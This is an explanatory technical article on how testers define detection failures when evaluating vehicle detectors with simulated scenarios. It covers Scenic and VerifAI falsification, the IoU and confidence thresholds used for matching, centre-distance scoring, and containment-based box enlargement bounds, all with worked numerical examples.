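# What counts as a detection failure in scenario-based testing of vehicle detectors

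## How a simulated scene tests a vehicle detector

A vehicle detector is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image of a road and returns a box around each car it finds. Developers of automated vehicles can test a detector on photographs, but people have to collect and label these first, and they rarely show uncommon situations such as the seconds before a crash. Scenario-based testing uses simulated scenes instead. The tester describes a kind of traffic situation, a simulator renders hundreds or thousands of images of it, and the detector runs on each one. The test usually produces a set of scenes on which the detector failed. That set depends partly on the detector and partly on what the tester decided beforehand to count as a failure.

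### From a scenario to a set of boxes

A scene is one concrete arrangement of cars, camera, light and weather, and a scenario is a description that many scenes could fit. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language, also called Scenic, for writing scenarios. It reads much like ordinary code, except that a range can replace a single number. The line `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` puts a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, and each run draws a new position. Anything the program leaves unspecified, such as the car's model or colour, gets a random default.

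A complete scenario needs only about a dozen lines of code. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which a car cuts across a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. The program picks a random time of day between 6:00 and 18:00 and places the ego vehicle, which carries the detector under test, at a fixed point on the map. It then places the other car at a random spot on the part of the island that the ego vehicle's camera can see, turned by up to 90 degrees either way. The other car must be wholly in view, in the right half of the view, and between 5 and 20 metres away. The software draws scenes until one meets every requirement. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred draws for any reasonable scenario they tried, which took a few seconds.

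Both groups rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and passed the images to squeezeDet, a neural network for detecting objects on the road. Such a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "car") and a confidence score. SqueezeDet and the other detectors in the founding studies of 2017 to 2020 are long out of date, so their figures illustrate the effects of the definitions but are a poor guide to detectors today. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* lists a leading entry on KITTI, a benchmark of real road images, with an average precision (a summary of precision over different levels of recall) of 98% for cars.

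To judge the detector's boxes, the tester needs the ground truth, meaning the true position, size and class of every object in the scene. People have to label photographs by hand, but simulation software already has this information because it placed the cars. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses an image generator that pastes pictures of cars onto road backgrounds, so the correct box for each car follows from where the generator put it.

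The ground truth may be incomplete if the tester does not fully control the simulator. In one scenario that Kim and colleagues ran, the game added unscripted pedestrians close to the camera, and the detector often reported them as cars. The researchers could neither remove the pedestrians nor get any data about them from the game.

### Counting hits and errors

The next step is to match the detector's boxes to the real cars. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the studies above accept a box when its IoU with a car's true box exceeds 0.5. An accepted box is a true positive. A box that matches no car is a false positive, and a car with no accepted box is a miss, or false negative. Two ratios follow from these counts:

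- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the boxes that are correct
- recall = true positives / (true positives + misses), the share of the cars that the detector found

In a hypothetical scene with two cars, one near and one far, the detector returns three boxes. One box overlaps the near car with an IoU of 0.78, another overlaps the far car with an IoU of 0.62, and the third surrounds a hedge. The result is two true positives, one false positive and no missed cars. Precision is 2/3, or 67%, and recall is 2/2, or 100%.

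Precision and recall can differ widely on the same images. Fremont and colleagues found an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, that their network reported as three cars, giving 100% recall but only 33.3% precision. They then wrote nine scenarios around this image, varying features such as the background and the car's model and angle, and generated 150 images from each. Precision ranged from 50.5% to 80.3%, while recall never fell below 98.6%. A tester who counted only missed cars would have found almost nothing wrong in any of the nine scenarios. The difference was smaller in the same group's weather test, where precision dropped from 85.7% at sunny noon to 72.8% at rainy midnight, and recall only from 94.3% to 92.8%.

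### Failure as a choice of the tester

To sort scenes into passes and failures, a test also needs a rule for judging the detector's output. Kim and colleagues write the whole procedure as a chain of functions, e(h(g(f))). Here f is the list of features that defines a scene (positions, colours, weather, time), g renders it into an image, h is the detector, and e is a predicate that compares the detector's output with the ground truth and returns "correct" or "incorrect" for each scene. The simulator supplies g and the developer supplies h, but the tester has to choose e, since no property of the image determines it.

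*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of the specification, so what counts as a failure depends on who writes the specification. A complete vehicle has obvious candidate specifications, such as "never hit anything", but a detector has no obvious ones. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) noted that the field had no agreed formal definition of correctness for a learned component and called the problem especially tricky for perception.

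In their data-augmentation study, Dreossi and colleagues counted an image as a failure if precision or recall fell below 0.75. A year later, Kim and colleagues passed an image only if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, exceeded 0.8. Although the two papers share an author and a detector, the same image can pass under one rule and fail under the other.

The final cut-off is only one of the decisions that go into e. In the order in which they arise, the tester chooses:

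1. the overlap threshold, the IoU a box must reach to count as having found a car (the studies above use 0.5, while KITTI requires 0.7 for cars);
2. the confidence threshold, the score below which a box is dropped before the counting starts;
3. which cars the detector has to find, given that some are tiny or only partly visible;
4. how the errors on single cars add up to a verdict on the scene;
5. how many frames have to go wrong, if the test is a sequence rather than a still image;
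6. whether an error counts by itself, or only if the vehicle then does something it should not.

A car is partly visible when something in front of it hides part of it (occlusion) or when the edge of the image cuts part of it off (truncation).

The scene with two cars and three boxes shows the effect of the first three choices. In this example, the confidence scores are 0.95 for the box on the near car, 0.55 for the box on the far car and 0.35 for the box around the hedge. The far car and its box are both under 25 pixels tall, the minimum height at KITTI's middle level of difficulty. Every row below uses the 2018 rule that precision and recall must both reach 0.75.

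| Overlap threshold | Confidence threshold | Cars that count | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 100% | fail |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | pass |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | fail |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | near car only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | pass |

The image and the detector's output are the same in all four rows. Raising the confidence threshold removes the hedge, and the scene passes. Raising the overlap threshold then turns one imprecise box into two errors, because the box becomes a false positive and the far car becomes a miss. In the last row, an ignore rule excludes the far car and its box from scoring, so they neither lower nor raise the detector's score.

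All four verdicts are calculated correctly, and choosing between them requires information that isn't in the image. If the vehicle's software discards every box that scores below 0.5, the first row counts an error that the vehicle would never act on. The last row doesn't require the detector to find the far car, which is the car that matters most if it is approaching head-on at speed.

### Falsification

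Drawing scenes at random is a slow way to find rare failures. Falsification searches for them automatically. Corso and colleagues define it as finding an input for which the system's behaviour violates the specification. Such an input, or the run it produces, is called a counterexample. A bare "pass" doesn't indicate where to search next, so each run is usually given a numerical score. For a vehicle that must not collide, the score could be its smallest distance to another vehicle during the run. A low score means a near miss, and a score below a set threshold means a counterexample, so the search moves towards scenes with lower scores.

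*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes one tool for this, VerifAI, which takes Scenic programs as its description of the environment. It offers passive samplers, which ignore earlier results, and active samplers, which use them. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes the cycle of simulating a test case, evaluating the specification over the result, and using that evaluation to guide the choice of the next case.

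The tester's definition of failure influences which scenes a guided search generates, and then determines which of them count as failures. A search that scores scenes by recall alone will move towards cars that are hard to see, and nothing steers it towards hedges that resemble cars. The share of failing scenes in a guided search does not estimate how often a detector fails, because the search favours scenes that are likely to cause failures. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task, which requires a model of how likely each disturbance is in the real environment.

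The definition of failure affects the conclusions even when it doesn't guide the search. Kim and colleagues sampled their traffic-island program without feedback, and 34.7% of the scenes failed their F1 rule. They gave the "correct" and "incorrect" labels to a pattern-finding program, which returned a short description of the failing scenes. Its conditions included that the other car stood within 8.84 metres and was of one particular model. When they restricted the scenario to such scenes and generated 500 new images, 87.2% failed. This result is useful to a developer, but it explains what makes a scene fail that particular rule. A different e would have produced different labels and quite possibly a different pattern.

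### Detector errors, counterexamples and system failures

Reports use "failure" for events at three levels. A detector error is a single wrong output, such as a missed car or a hedge detected as a car. A counterexample scene is one where the detector's errors together violate the tester's requirement, so a scene can contain an error and still pass. A system failure is a violation by the whole vehicle, such as a collision. Observing a system failure requires a closed-loop test, in which the detector's output affects how the ego vehicle drives and therefore what happens next.

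A detection error can cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to test a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. They found in their search that the network did not detect the cones when the broken-down vehicle behind them was orange. In that scene, the car started changing lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

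System failures also happen with no detector involved. In the later, longer version of *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a driving program that had a planner and a controller but no perception component. The program had to turn right at an intersection while another car ran a red light, always staying more than 5 metres from that car. Across 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, it violated this requirement in about 21% and 17% of runs. A crash in a closed-loop test is therefore weak evidence against the detector until someone has checked the detector's output.

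The 2017 method of Dreossi and colleagues searches for misclassifications that make the full system violate its requirements. They compared how an emergency braking system behaves with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong, to find the driving conditions in which a classifier's mistakes could change the outcome. The method then concentrates its search for real misclassifications on those conditions and simulates the full system to test whether each one leads to a violation.

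Testers who judge the whole vehicle's behavior must still choose which requirement defines a failure. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports simulations of an automated vehicle with artificial perception errors. Missed detections and phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in perceived positions brought the vehicle significantly closer to other objects without a significant rise in collisions. The drift therefore looks harmless if the vehicle is only required to avoid collisions, but may not if it must also keep its distance.

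How a benchmark combines violations over a drive can also change which drive scores worse. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark that runs Scenic scenarios in the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive, scores the rule about keeping clear of other vehicles by the largest violation during the drive, and offers the sum of all violations as an alternative. Suppose the vehicle in one drive comes 3 metres too close at a single moment, and the vehicle in another is half a metre too close at ten moments. The first drive is worse by the largest violation (3 against 0.5) but better by the sum (3 against 5).

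## Misses and misplaced boxes: how much overlap counts as finding a car

To add up errors over a scene or a drive, a tester first needs a rule for whether a given box has found a given car. For boxes in an image, the rule is nearly always a minimum IoU. That number is hard to picture. A box with an IoU of 0.5 is usually closer to the car than "half wrong" would suggest.

### How far off a box can be

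Suppose a car's true box has width w, and the detector returns a box of the same size that sits a distance d too far to one side. The two boxes share a strip of width w − d and together span a width of w + d. Their heights are equal and cancel out, so

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

Setting the IoU equal to a threshold t and solving for d gives the largest shift that the threshold allows:

d / w = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

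With a threshold of 0.5, the box can be off by up to a third of the car's width, and with 0.7 by up to about 18%. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, that is 60 and 32 centimetres. Seen from the side, the same car might be 4.5 metres long, so with a threshold of 0.5 the box could be up to 1.5 metres too far forward or back.

A box that is off both sideways and vertically can be off by less in each direction than a box that is off in only one. If the two offsets are the same fraction of the box's width and height, the limit is 18% each way at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5 and 9% at 0.7. If the box has the right centre but the wrong size, its sides can be about 41% too long at 0.5 or about 20% too long at 0.7.

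The same threshold is even stricter for 3D cuboids, because errors in a third dimension also reduce the overlap. Camera-only detectors have particular difficulty with distance. If a 4.5-metre-long car is 40 metres ahead, seen from behind, and the predicted cuboid is perfect except for a 2% error in distance, or 80 centimetres, the IoU is 3.7/5.3. This is just under 0.70, so the cuboid fails the 0.7 threshold. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) uses both 0.7 and 0.5 when scoring camera-based detectors on KITTI's cars.

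### Matching boxes to cars

IoU compares one box with one car, so a scene with several of each also needs a matching step. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *TIDE*, which presents a toolkit for analysing detector errors. Each real object gets at most one box, which must have the right class and enough overlap. If several boxes qualify, the one with the highest overlap counts as the true positive and the rest are false positives.

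Many benchmarks match boxes to cars greedily, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) does. The program takes the boxes one at a time, pairs each with a car not yet matched, and never changes a pair afterward. Optimal matching finds the assignment with the most accepted pairs. The two methods can give different results when cars overlap in the image, as they do in a queue of traffic.

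*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that, under one-to-one matching, a single box around two cars can count as two misses and a false positive. If two cars of equal size are side by side with a gap of a fifth of a car's width between them, a tight box around both is 2.2 car widths across. Its IoU with each car is 1/2.2, or 0.45, so it matches neither under the 0.5 rule. If the cars instead overlap by a fifth of a width, the IoU with each is 1/1.8, or 0.56, so the box counts as a true positive for one car and only the other is missed.

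### Why a car has no accepted box

A detector can miss a car in several ways, and a tester who keeps the detector's raw output can tell them apart. The detector may have returned no box near the car. It may have placed a good box there but scored it below the confidence threshold, so the software discarded it. It may have placed the box well but labeled it "truck". Or it may have labeled the box "car" but placed it where it overlaps the car too little to count.

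Bolya and colleagues sort errors from the detector's final output, using IoU limits of 0.1 and 0.5. A misplaced box, meaning one of the right class with an IoU between those limits, is a localisation error. A box with an IoU above 0.5 on an object of another class is a classification error, and a box that is both misplaced and mislabelled has its own category. An object counts as missed outright if none of these errors accounts for it. A car whose box fell below the confidence threshold is therefore in the same category as a car with no box.

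Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects back through two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find out what had gone wrong inside the network. Both detectors start with many candidate regions. A regressor adjusts each region's edges, and a classifier scores each region for every class. The detector then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box wherever several overlap. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%, with an overlap threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.3.

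| Where the object was lost | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate region fitted it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The regressor moved a good region off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took it for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier took it for another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| The last step kept a worse box with a higher score | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In the third row, at least one region fitted the object, but no class score for it reached 0.3. So most of these misses were low-scoring boxes, and some would presumably have become detections at a lower confidence threshold. That doesn't mean the detectors nearly found the objects, because RetinaNet starts from 163,206 regions for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, enough that one will fit almost anything.

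Judged from the output alone, about 40% of the misses involved a misplaced box, but the classifier caused most of these and the regressor almost none. The detector often had a well-placed box and lost it, for instance because a badly placed one scored higher and the last step kept that one. If the same holds for road scenes, a misplaced box in a simulation is poor evidence that the detector can't place boxes accurately, and training it to draw tighter ones may not help.

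These results may not hold for other overlap thresholds or other images. Miller and colleagues used an overlap threshold of 0.5 to decide whether a region fitted, and at 0.7 the regressor would probably account for more of the misses. The causes also varied a lot between sets of images. In pictures from robots exploring underground, the classifier mistook the object for background in 83% to 95% of misses, while for household objects seen from odd angles it mostly chose the wrong class. The shares could be different for simulated traffic.

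### One misplaced box, two errors

A box that falls just short of the overlap threshold counts as two errors, a false positive and a miss. With one car in the scene, one predicted box and a threshold of 0.5, precision and recall are both 100% at an IoU of 0.51 and both zero at 0.49.

A box that falls just short of the overlap threshold can score worse than no box at all. Suppose a detector finds three of the four cars in a scene. If it returns nothing for the fourth, precision is 100%, recall is 75%, and F1 is 0.86. If it returns a box on the fourth car with an IoU of 0.45, precision drops to 75% and F1 to 0.75. Under the rule of Kim and colleagues, which requires an F1 score above 0.8, the first result passes and the second fails. Yet only the second gives the vehicle's software a fair idea of where the fourth car is.

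Precision and recall also don't show what kind of error the detector made. Fremont and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 5,000 images from an existing synthetic data set and tested it on 200 images in which one car partly hides another. Precision was 62.8%, compared with 72.9% on images from the original data set, and they took this as a sign of lower-quality boxes. That is plausible, but duplicate boxes and phantom cars also lower precision. The IoU values of the rejected boxes would have shown which explanation was right, since misplaced boxes tend to score somewhat below the threshold and phantom cars score near zero.

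### The thresholds in use

Fremont and colleagues call their threshold of 0.5 "the common practice", and it is still the default. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give 0.5 as the typical threshold for a car detector in their paper on *VISLIX*, a tool that helps experts find situations where a detector does badly.

Overlap thresholds vary more among benchmarks. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars but 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. COCO averages a detector's results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The ImageNet challenge relaxes its threshold for objects smaller than about 25 by 25 pixels, because an error of a few pixels can cause a good detection of such a small object to be rejected. The change affects 5.5% of the objects in its validation images.

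nuScenes, a large driving data set recorded in Boston and Singapore, gave up on overlap for matching. *nuScenes* (2019) accepts a predicted cuboid if its centre lies close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class, measured flat on the ground. It calculates average precision with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and takes the mean. Size, orientation and remaining position errors get separate scores, which it calculates for the boxes matched within 2 metres.

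A predicted box can pass a centre-distance threshold but fail an IoU threshold, or the reverse. The table below uses a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, seen from above, and a predicted box of the same size.

| Error in the predicted box | IoU | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.7 | Centre within 0.5 m | Centre within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m sideways | 0.64 | accept | reject | accept | accept |
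| 0.7 m lengthwise | 0.73 | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| 0.9 m sideways | 0.33 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 1.9 m sideways | 0 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| right centre, turned by 90° | 0.25 | reject | reject | accept | accept |

The fourth box doesn't touch the car at all, and the 2-metre rule still counts the car as found. The last box shows a car parked across the lane when it is really driving along it, and centre distance doesn't register the difference. (nuScenes would record it in the orientation score.)

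*nuScenes* has a good reason for accepting this. Objects that take up little ground, such as pedestrians and bicycles, drop to an IoU of zero after a small position error, which leaves nothing to compare. With KITTI's IoU thresholds, the camera-based detectors in the *nuScenes* comparison all scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles. With a 2-metre limit, MonoDIS clearly beat the other camera-based detectors, and on bicycles it also beat the detectors that used lidar, a laser scanner. The choice of measure mattered less for cars.

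A second reason is that lidar often returns only a few points from one side of an object. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that such sparse data often can't support an estimate of the object's exact extent, so it makes sense to score finding the object separately. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) calls IoU unstable for the partial views from its low-mounted scanner. Averaging over four distance limits is fine for ranking detectors, but counting hits and misses requires a single limit. The bicycle study used 2 metres and a minimum confidence of 0.3.

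Neither reason fully applies to a camera test for cars, because cars are large and drawing a box in the image doesn't require estimating distance.

### How the thresholds change the set of counterexamples

Raising the overlap threshold can only add counterexamples, provided that the matching is optimal and everything else stays fixed. A stricter threshold can rule out pairs of boxes and cars but can't create new ones, so the number of true positives can't rise. Because the numbers of boxes and cars don't change, precision, recall and F1 can't rise either. Every scene that fails at 0.5 therefore also fails at 0.7.

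If a tester records the highest overlap threshold at which each scene still passes, they can later work out which scenes fail at any given threshold without rendering them again.

The guarantee can fail when the matching isn't optimal. Suppose two cars, each 100 pixels wide and equally tall, overlap in the image, with the second starting 43 pixels to the right of the first. Box 1 has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.55 with the first car and 0.75 with the second. Box 2 has a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.80 with the first car and 0.30 with the second. Suppose also that a program assigns each car in turn the most confident unused box above the IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the first car gets box 1, and the scene fails because box 2 overlaps the second car too little to match it. At 0.7, box 1 no longer qualifies for the first car, so the first car gets box 2, the second gets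 box 1, and the scene passes. Optimal matching finds both pairs at either threshold.

The scenes that a higher threshold adds are mostly ones where the detector found the car but misplaced the box. Bolya and colleagues scored the detections of one network, Mask R-CNN, on COCO at five thresholds. The last two columns show how many points of average precision the network would gain from correcting all its misplaced boxes and from correcting all its misses.

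| Overlap threshold | Average precision | Cost of misplaced boxes | Cost of outright misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 57.1 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 36.1 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 55.1 | 4.9 |

As the overlap threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty for misplaced boxes nearly triples, while the penalty for outright misses stays the same. A falsification search with a threshold of 0.7 is therefore likely to return many scenes in which the detector detected the car but drew a loose box. A developer looking for cars the detector misses will have to filter those scenes out.

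The confidence threshold works differently. Raising it deletes boxes, so recall can only fall or stay the same. Precision can move either way, depending on whether the deleted boxes were wrong or right. Here are three made-up scenes under the 2018 rule of Dreossi and colleagues (at least 0.75 for both precision and recall):

| Scene | Scores of correct boxes | Score of false positive | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
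|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two cars | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4 | fail (precision 67%) | pass |
| B: two cars | 0.9, 0.4 | none | pass | fail (recall 50%) |
| C: three cars | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | pass | fail (precision and recall 67%) |

At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the only counterexample is scene A, while at 0.5 the counterexamples are scenes B and C. In scene C, precision falls as the threshold rises because the higher threshold removes a correct box and keeps a high-scoring false positive. Two correct reports on the same detector and images could therefore list entirely different failures if they used different thresholds. This can't happen if the rule uses only recall, because raising the threshold can then only add failures.

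### Whether 0.5 is more than a convention

Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung (2025), in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, report that several researchers consider the choice of an IoU threshold arbitrary. The best argument for 0.5, though, is that two people who draw a box around the same object don't draw exactly the same box. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung cite average IoUs of 0.87 and 0.88 from earlier comparisons of human annotations, and found an average of 0.89 between original and corrected COCO boxes.

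They also show how far this noise can distort a score. The detector's IoU with the true box differs from its IoU with the label by at most 1 minus the IoU between the label and the true box. If the label and the true box have an IoU of 0.88, a detector with a measured IoU of 0.5 could have a true IoU anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. For objects under 32 pixels in both width and height, the original and corrected labels had an IoU of only about 0.80, which widens the range to between 0.3 and 0.7. A high threshold on small objects would therefore partly measure how accurately people drew the boxes. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localisation errors on COCO and traced 30 of them to bad annotations.

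This argument is much weaker in a simulator, because the software knows exactly where the car is. Some ambiguity may remain if the detector learned from human labels. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung show a vehicle whose annotators disagreed about whether the box should include the mirror. A detector trained on boxes without mirrors will look slightly wrong in a simulator that includes them, but the difference is only a few percent, which hardly justifies a tolerance of a third of the car's width.

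A second argument for a threshold of 0.5 is mathematical. If a predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with a car, the car's true box must cover more than half of the predicted box. Two cars whose true boxes don't overlap can't both do that, so no predicted box can match both. With a lower threshold, one box could match both, because a box drawn tightly around two touching cars of equal size has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each. This makes 0.5 the lowest threshold that keeps matching unambiguous when true boxes don't overlap. The advantage is limited to matching boxes to cars, and it disappears in dense traffic, where true boxes overlap.

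Bolya and colleagues observe that the need for precision depends on the task: a doctor can correct a rough box around a tumour, but a robot that is slightly wrong about an object's position may fail to grip it. For driving, the most direct evidence comes from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023). They tested 16 lidar-based detectors in the same simulated vehicle, drove each over 36 routes in CARLA, and checked which detection scores predicted good driving. Their driving score combines route completion with collisions and traffic violations. Average precision had a correlation of 0.80 with that score when boxes were matched at an IoU threshold of 0.7, and 0.82 when they were matched by centre distance with a limit of 1 metre.

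Schreier and colleagues conclude that centre distance is the better criterion. A gap of 0.02 is weak evidence with 16 data points, especially since these came from only eight designs, each at two stages of training, and all used the same planner. The researchers also didn't test an IoU of 0.5. A score that ranks whole detectors well can still be a bad guide to which individual scenes are dangerous.

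A tester could instead base the threshold on how much space the vehicle leaves when it passes other cars. Suppose the planner leaves 50 centimetres when passing a parked car 1.8 metres wide. A correctly sized box that is 50 centimetres too far to one side has an IoU of 1.3/2.3, or 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept errors as large as the gap. If the planner leaves a metre, an IoU of 0.29 is enough, and many of the counterexamples at 0.5 would be cases where the vehicle could still pass safely.

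## Whether a box that passes the overlap test covers the car

An overlap threshold limits how badly a box can fit, but not which part of the car it can leave out. A box with an IoU of 0.6 might be a loose rectangle around the whole car, or it might cover three fifths of the car and leave out the rest. If the planner (the software that chooses the vehicle's path) relies on these boxes, it will keep clear of the car in the first case but may clip it in the second.

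### The containment argument

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) propose instead that a pedestrian detection is safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. They assume the planner keeps the car out of predicted boxes and treats everything outside them as free space. The car then can't hit a pedestrian who is entirely inside a box, however oversized the box is, but it can hit one who is partly outside.

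A box that covers the full height of a car but only the left 60% of its width has an IoU of 0.6. It passes at a threshold of 0.5, yet it leaves out 72 centimetres of a car 1.8 metres wide. A box centred on the car but 1.5 times as wide and 1.5 times as tall contains the whole car, but it fails because its IoU is only 0.44. If a tester required containment instead of overlap, the first scene would become a counterexample and the second would no longer be one.

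A box with an IoU of at least *a* covers at least a fraction *a* of the car, so it can leave out at most 1 − *a* of the car's width. For a car 1.8 metres wide, it can leave out up to 90 centimetres at a threshold of 0.5 and 54 centimetres at 0.7. If a planner leaves 50 centimetres when passing a parked car, a threshold of 0.57 is enough when the box is the right size, but the threshold has to be 0.72 if the box can be any size.

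### Free space, buffers and oversized boxes

Whether it is dangerous for a box to leave a strip of the car uncovered depends on how the planner uses the boxes. A box in an image gives the directions in which a car lies but not its distance, and most planning happens on a map of the road seen from above. The uncovered strip becomes free space on that map only if the software works out the car's width from the edges of the box. Covering the whole car in the image also doesn't guarantee safety on the road, because a 3D box that is too large and too far away can still enclose the car in the camera's view. Some recent driving models learn detection and planning together instead of passing finished boxes to a separate planner, which makes the effect of an uncovered strip harder to determine.

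The assumption that the planner keeps no buffer is the weakest. Cheng and colleagues openly assume this to keep the argument simple, but a real planner leaves some room around obstacles. With a buffer of 50 centimetres, a box that leaves out 20 centimetres of the car does no harm.

Oversized boxes can also cause accidents. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a box protruding into the automated vehicle's path can make the planner brake suddenly, and the car behind may then run into it. A rule that only requires the box to contain the detected car can't catch this, since a box that fills the entire image would always pass. A tester who uses containment must therefore also limit how far the box may extend beyond the detected car.

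### How much a box has to grow

A developer can get containment from an imprecise detector by enlarging every box before passing it to the planner. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved how much enlargement is enough for upright boxes in an image. If the IoU is at least a, the developer keeps the centre of the predicted box fixed and multiplies its width and height by

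k = (2 − a) / a

The enlarged box always covers the car's true box, and no smaller factor does so in every case.

The worst case is a box that is too narrow and sits at one end of the car. If the car has width L, and the predicted box has the same height but width aL and is flush with the car's left side, the IoU is a. To reach the car's right side, the box's right edge has to move by L − aL. The box grows equally in both directions, so its half-width has to increase from aL/2 to aL/2 + L − aL, a factor of (2 − a)/a.

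To show that nothing is worse than this, the proof starts from the overlap, meaning the rectangle that the two boxes share.

1. The two boxes together cover at least as much area as the car's box alone. The overlap is therefore at least a share a of the car's box.
2. The car's box is at most 1/a times as wide as the overlap. (The width ratio times the height ratio is at most 1/a, and neither ratio can be less than 1 because the overlap lies inside the car's box.)
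3. If the overlap has width x, the car's box extends at most x/a − x beyond it on either side. The overlap's half-width therefore has to grow from x/2 to at most x/2 + x/a − x, which is a factor of 2/a − 1, or (2 − a)/a. The same holds for the height.
4. The predicted box contains the overlap, and still contains it after both grow by the same factor about their own centres. The enlarged predicted box therefore contains the enlarged overlap, which contains the car's box.

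For a = 0.5 the factor is 1.5/0.5 = 3. In the worst case, a 90-centimetre-wide box on the left half of a 1.8-metre-wide car grows to 2.7 metres wide. It just reaches the car's right side and extends 90 centimetres past the left side, over empty road. For a = 0.7 the factor is 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86.

The drawback is that the developer has to enlarge the good boxes too, because the software can't distinguish them from the bad ones. With a factor of 3, a perfect box around a car 1.8 metres wide becomes 5.4 metres wide. If the car is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, the box extends 95 centimetres into the neighbouring lane on each side, and a planner that treats the whole box as occupied may not let the vehicle pass. With a factor of 1.86, the box is 3.3 metres wide and just fits in the lane.

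Solving the formula for a gives the IoU that a detector needs if the enlargement is fixed in advance:

IoU = 2 / (1 + k)

An enlargement factor of 1.5 requires an IoU of 0.8, and a factor of 1.1 requires about 0.95. With no enlargement (k = 1), the required IoU is 1, so no commonly used overlap threshold guarantees that an accepted box covers the car.

### The worst case and the measured boxes

Schuster and colleagues compared their formula with the boxes from a real detector. They trained YOLOv5s, a small and now dated network, on images from CARLA, holding back 82 of the 820 training images for validation. They ran the network on the training images with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and measured how much wider each box had to be to cover its car.

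| Minimum IoU | Factor from the theorem | Largest factor measured | Mean factor | Mean plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.667 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 1.468 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 1.428 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 1.291 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 1.112 |

At a minimum IoU of 0.5, the average box needed only 7.5% more width, while the theorem requires 200%. This is partly because most boxes fitted far better than the minimum, and partly because the extra width needed depends on how the box is misaligned. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways until its IoU is 0.5 needs only 67% more width, and a box that is half as wide as the car but correctly centred needs 100%. Only a box that is both too narrow and flush with one side of the car needs 200%.

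The average factor is too small to use, even with a generous margin added. The largest factor at 0.5 is about ten standard deviations above the mean, so the usual engineering allowance of three standard deviations would have left at least one car partly uncovered, as would an allowance of six (a factor of 1.78). A falsification search looks for the few boxes that are much worse than the rest.

The measured enlargement factors are also probably too low for new scenes, because the network had trained on the images used to measure them. When Cheng and colleagues wrote their argument for measured factors as a formal proof, they had to assume that whatever holds on the training images holds everywhere the vehicle drives. They call this assumption extremely strong.

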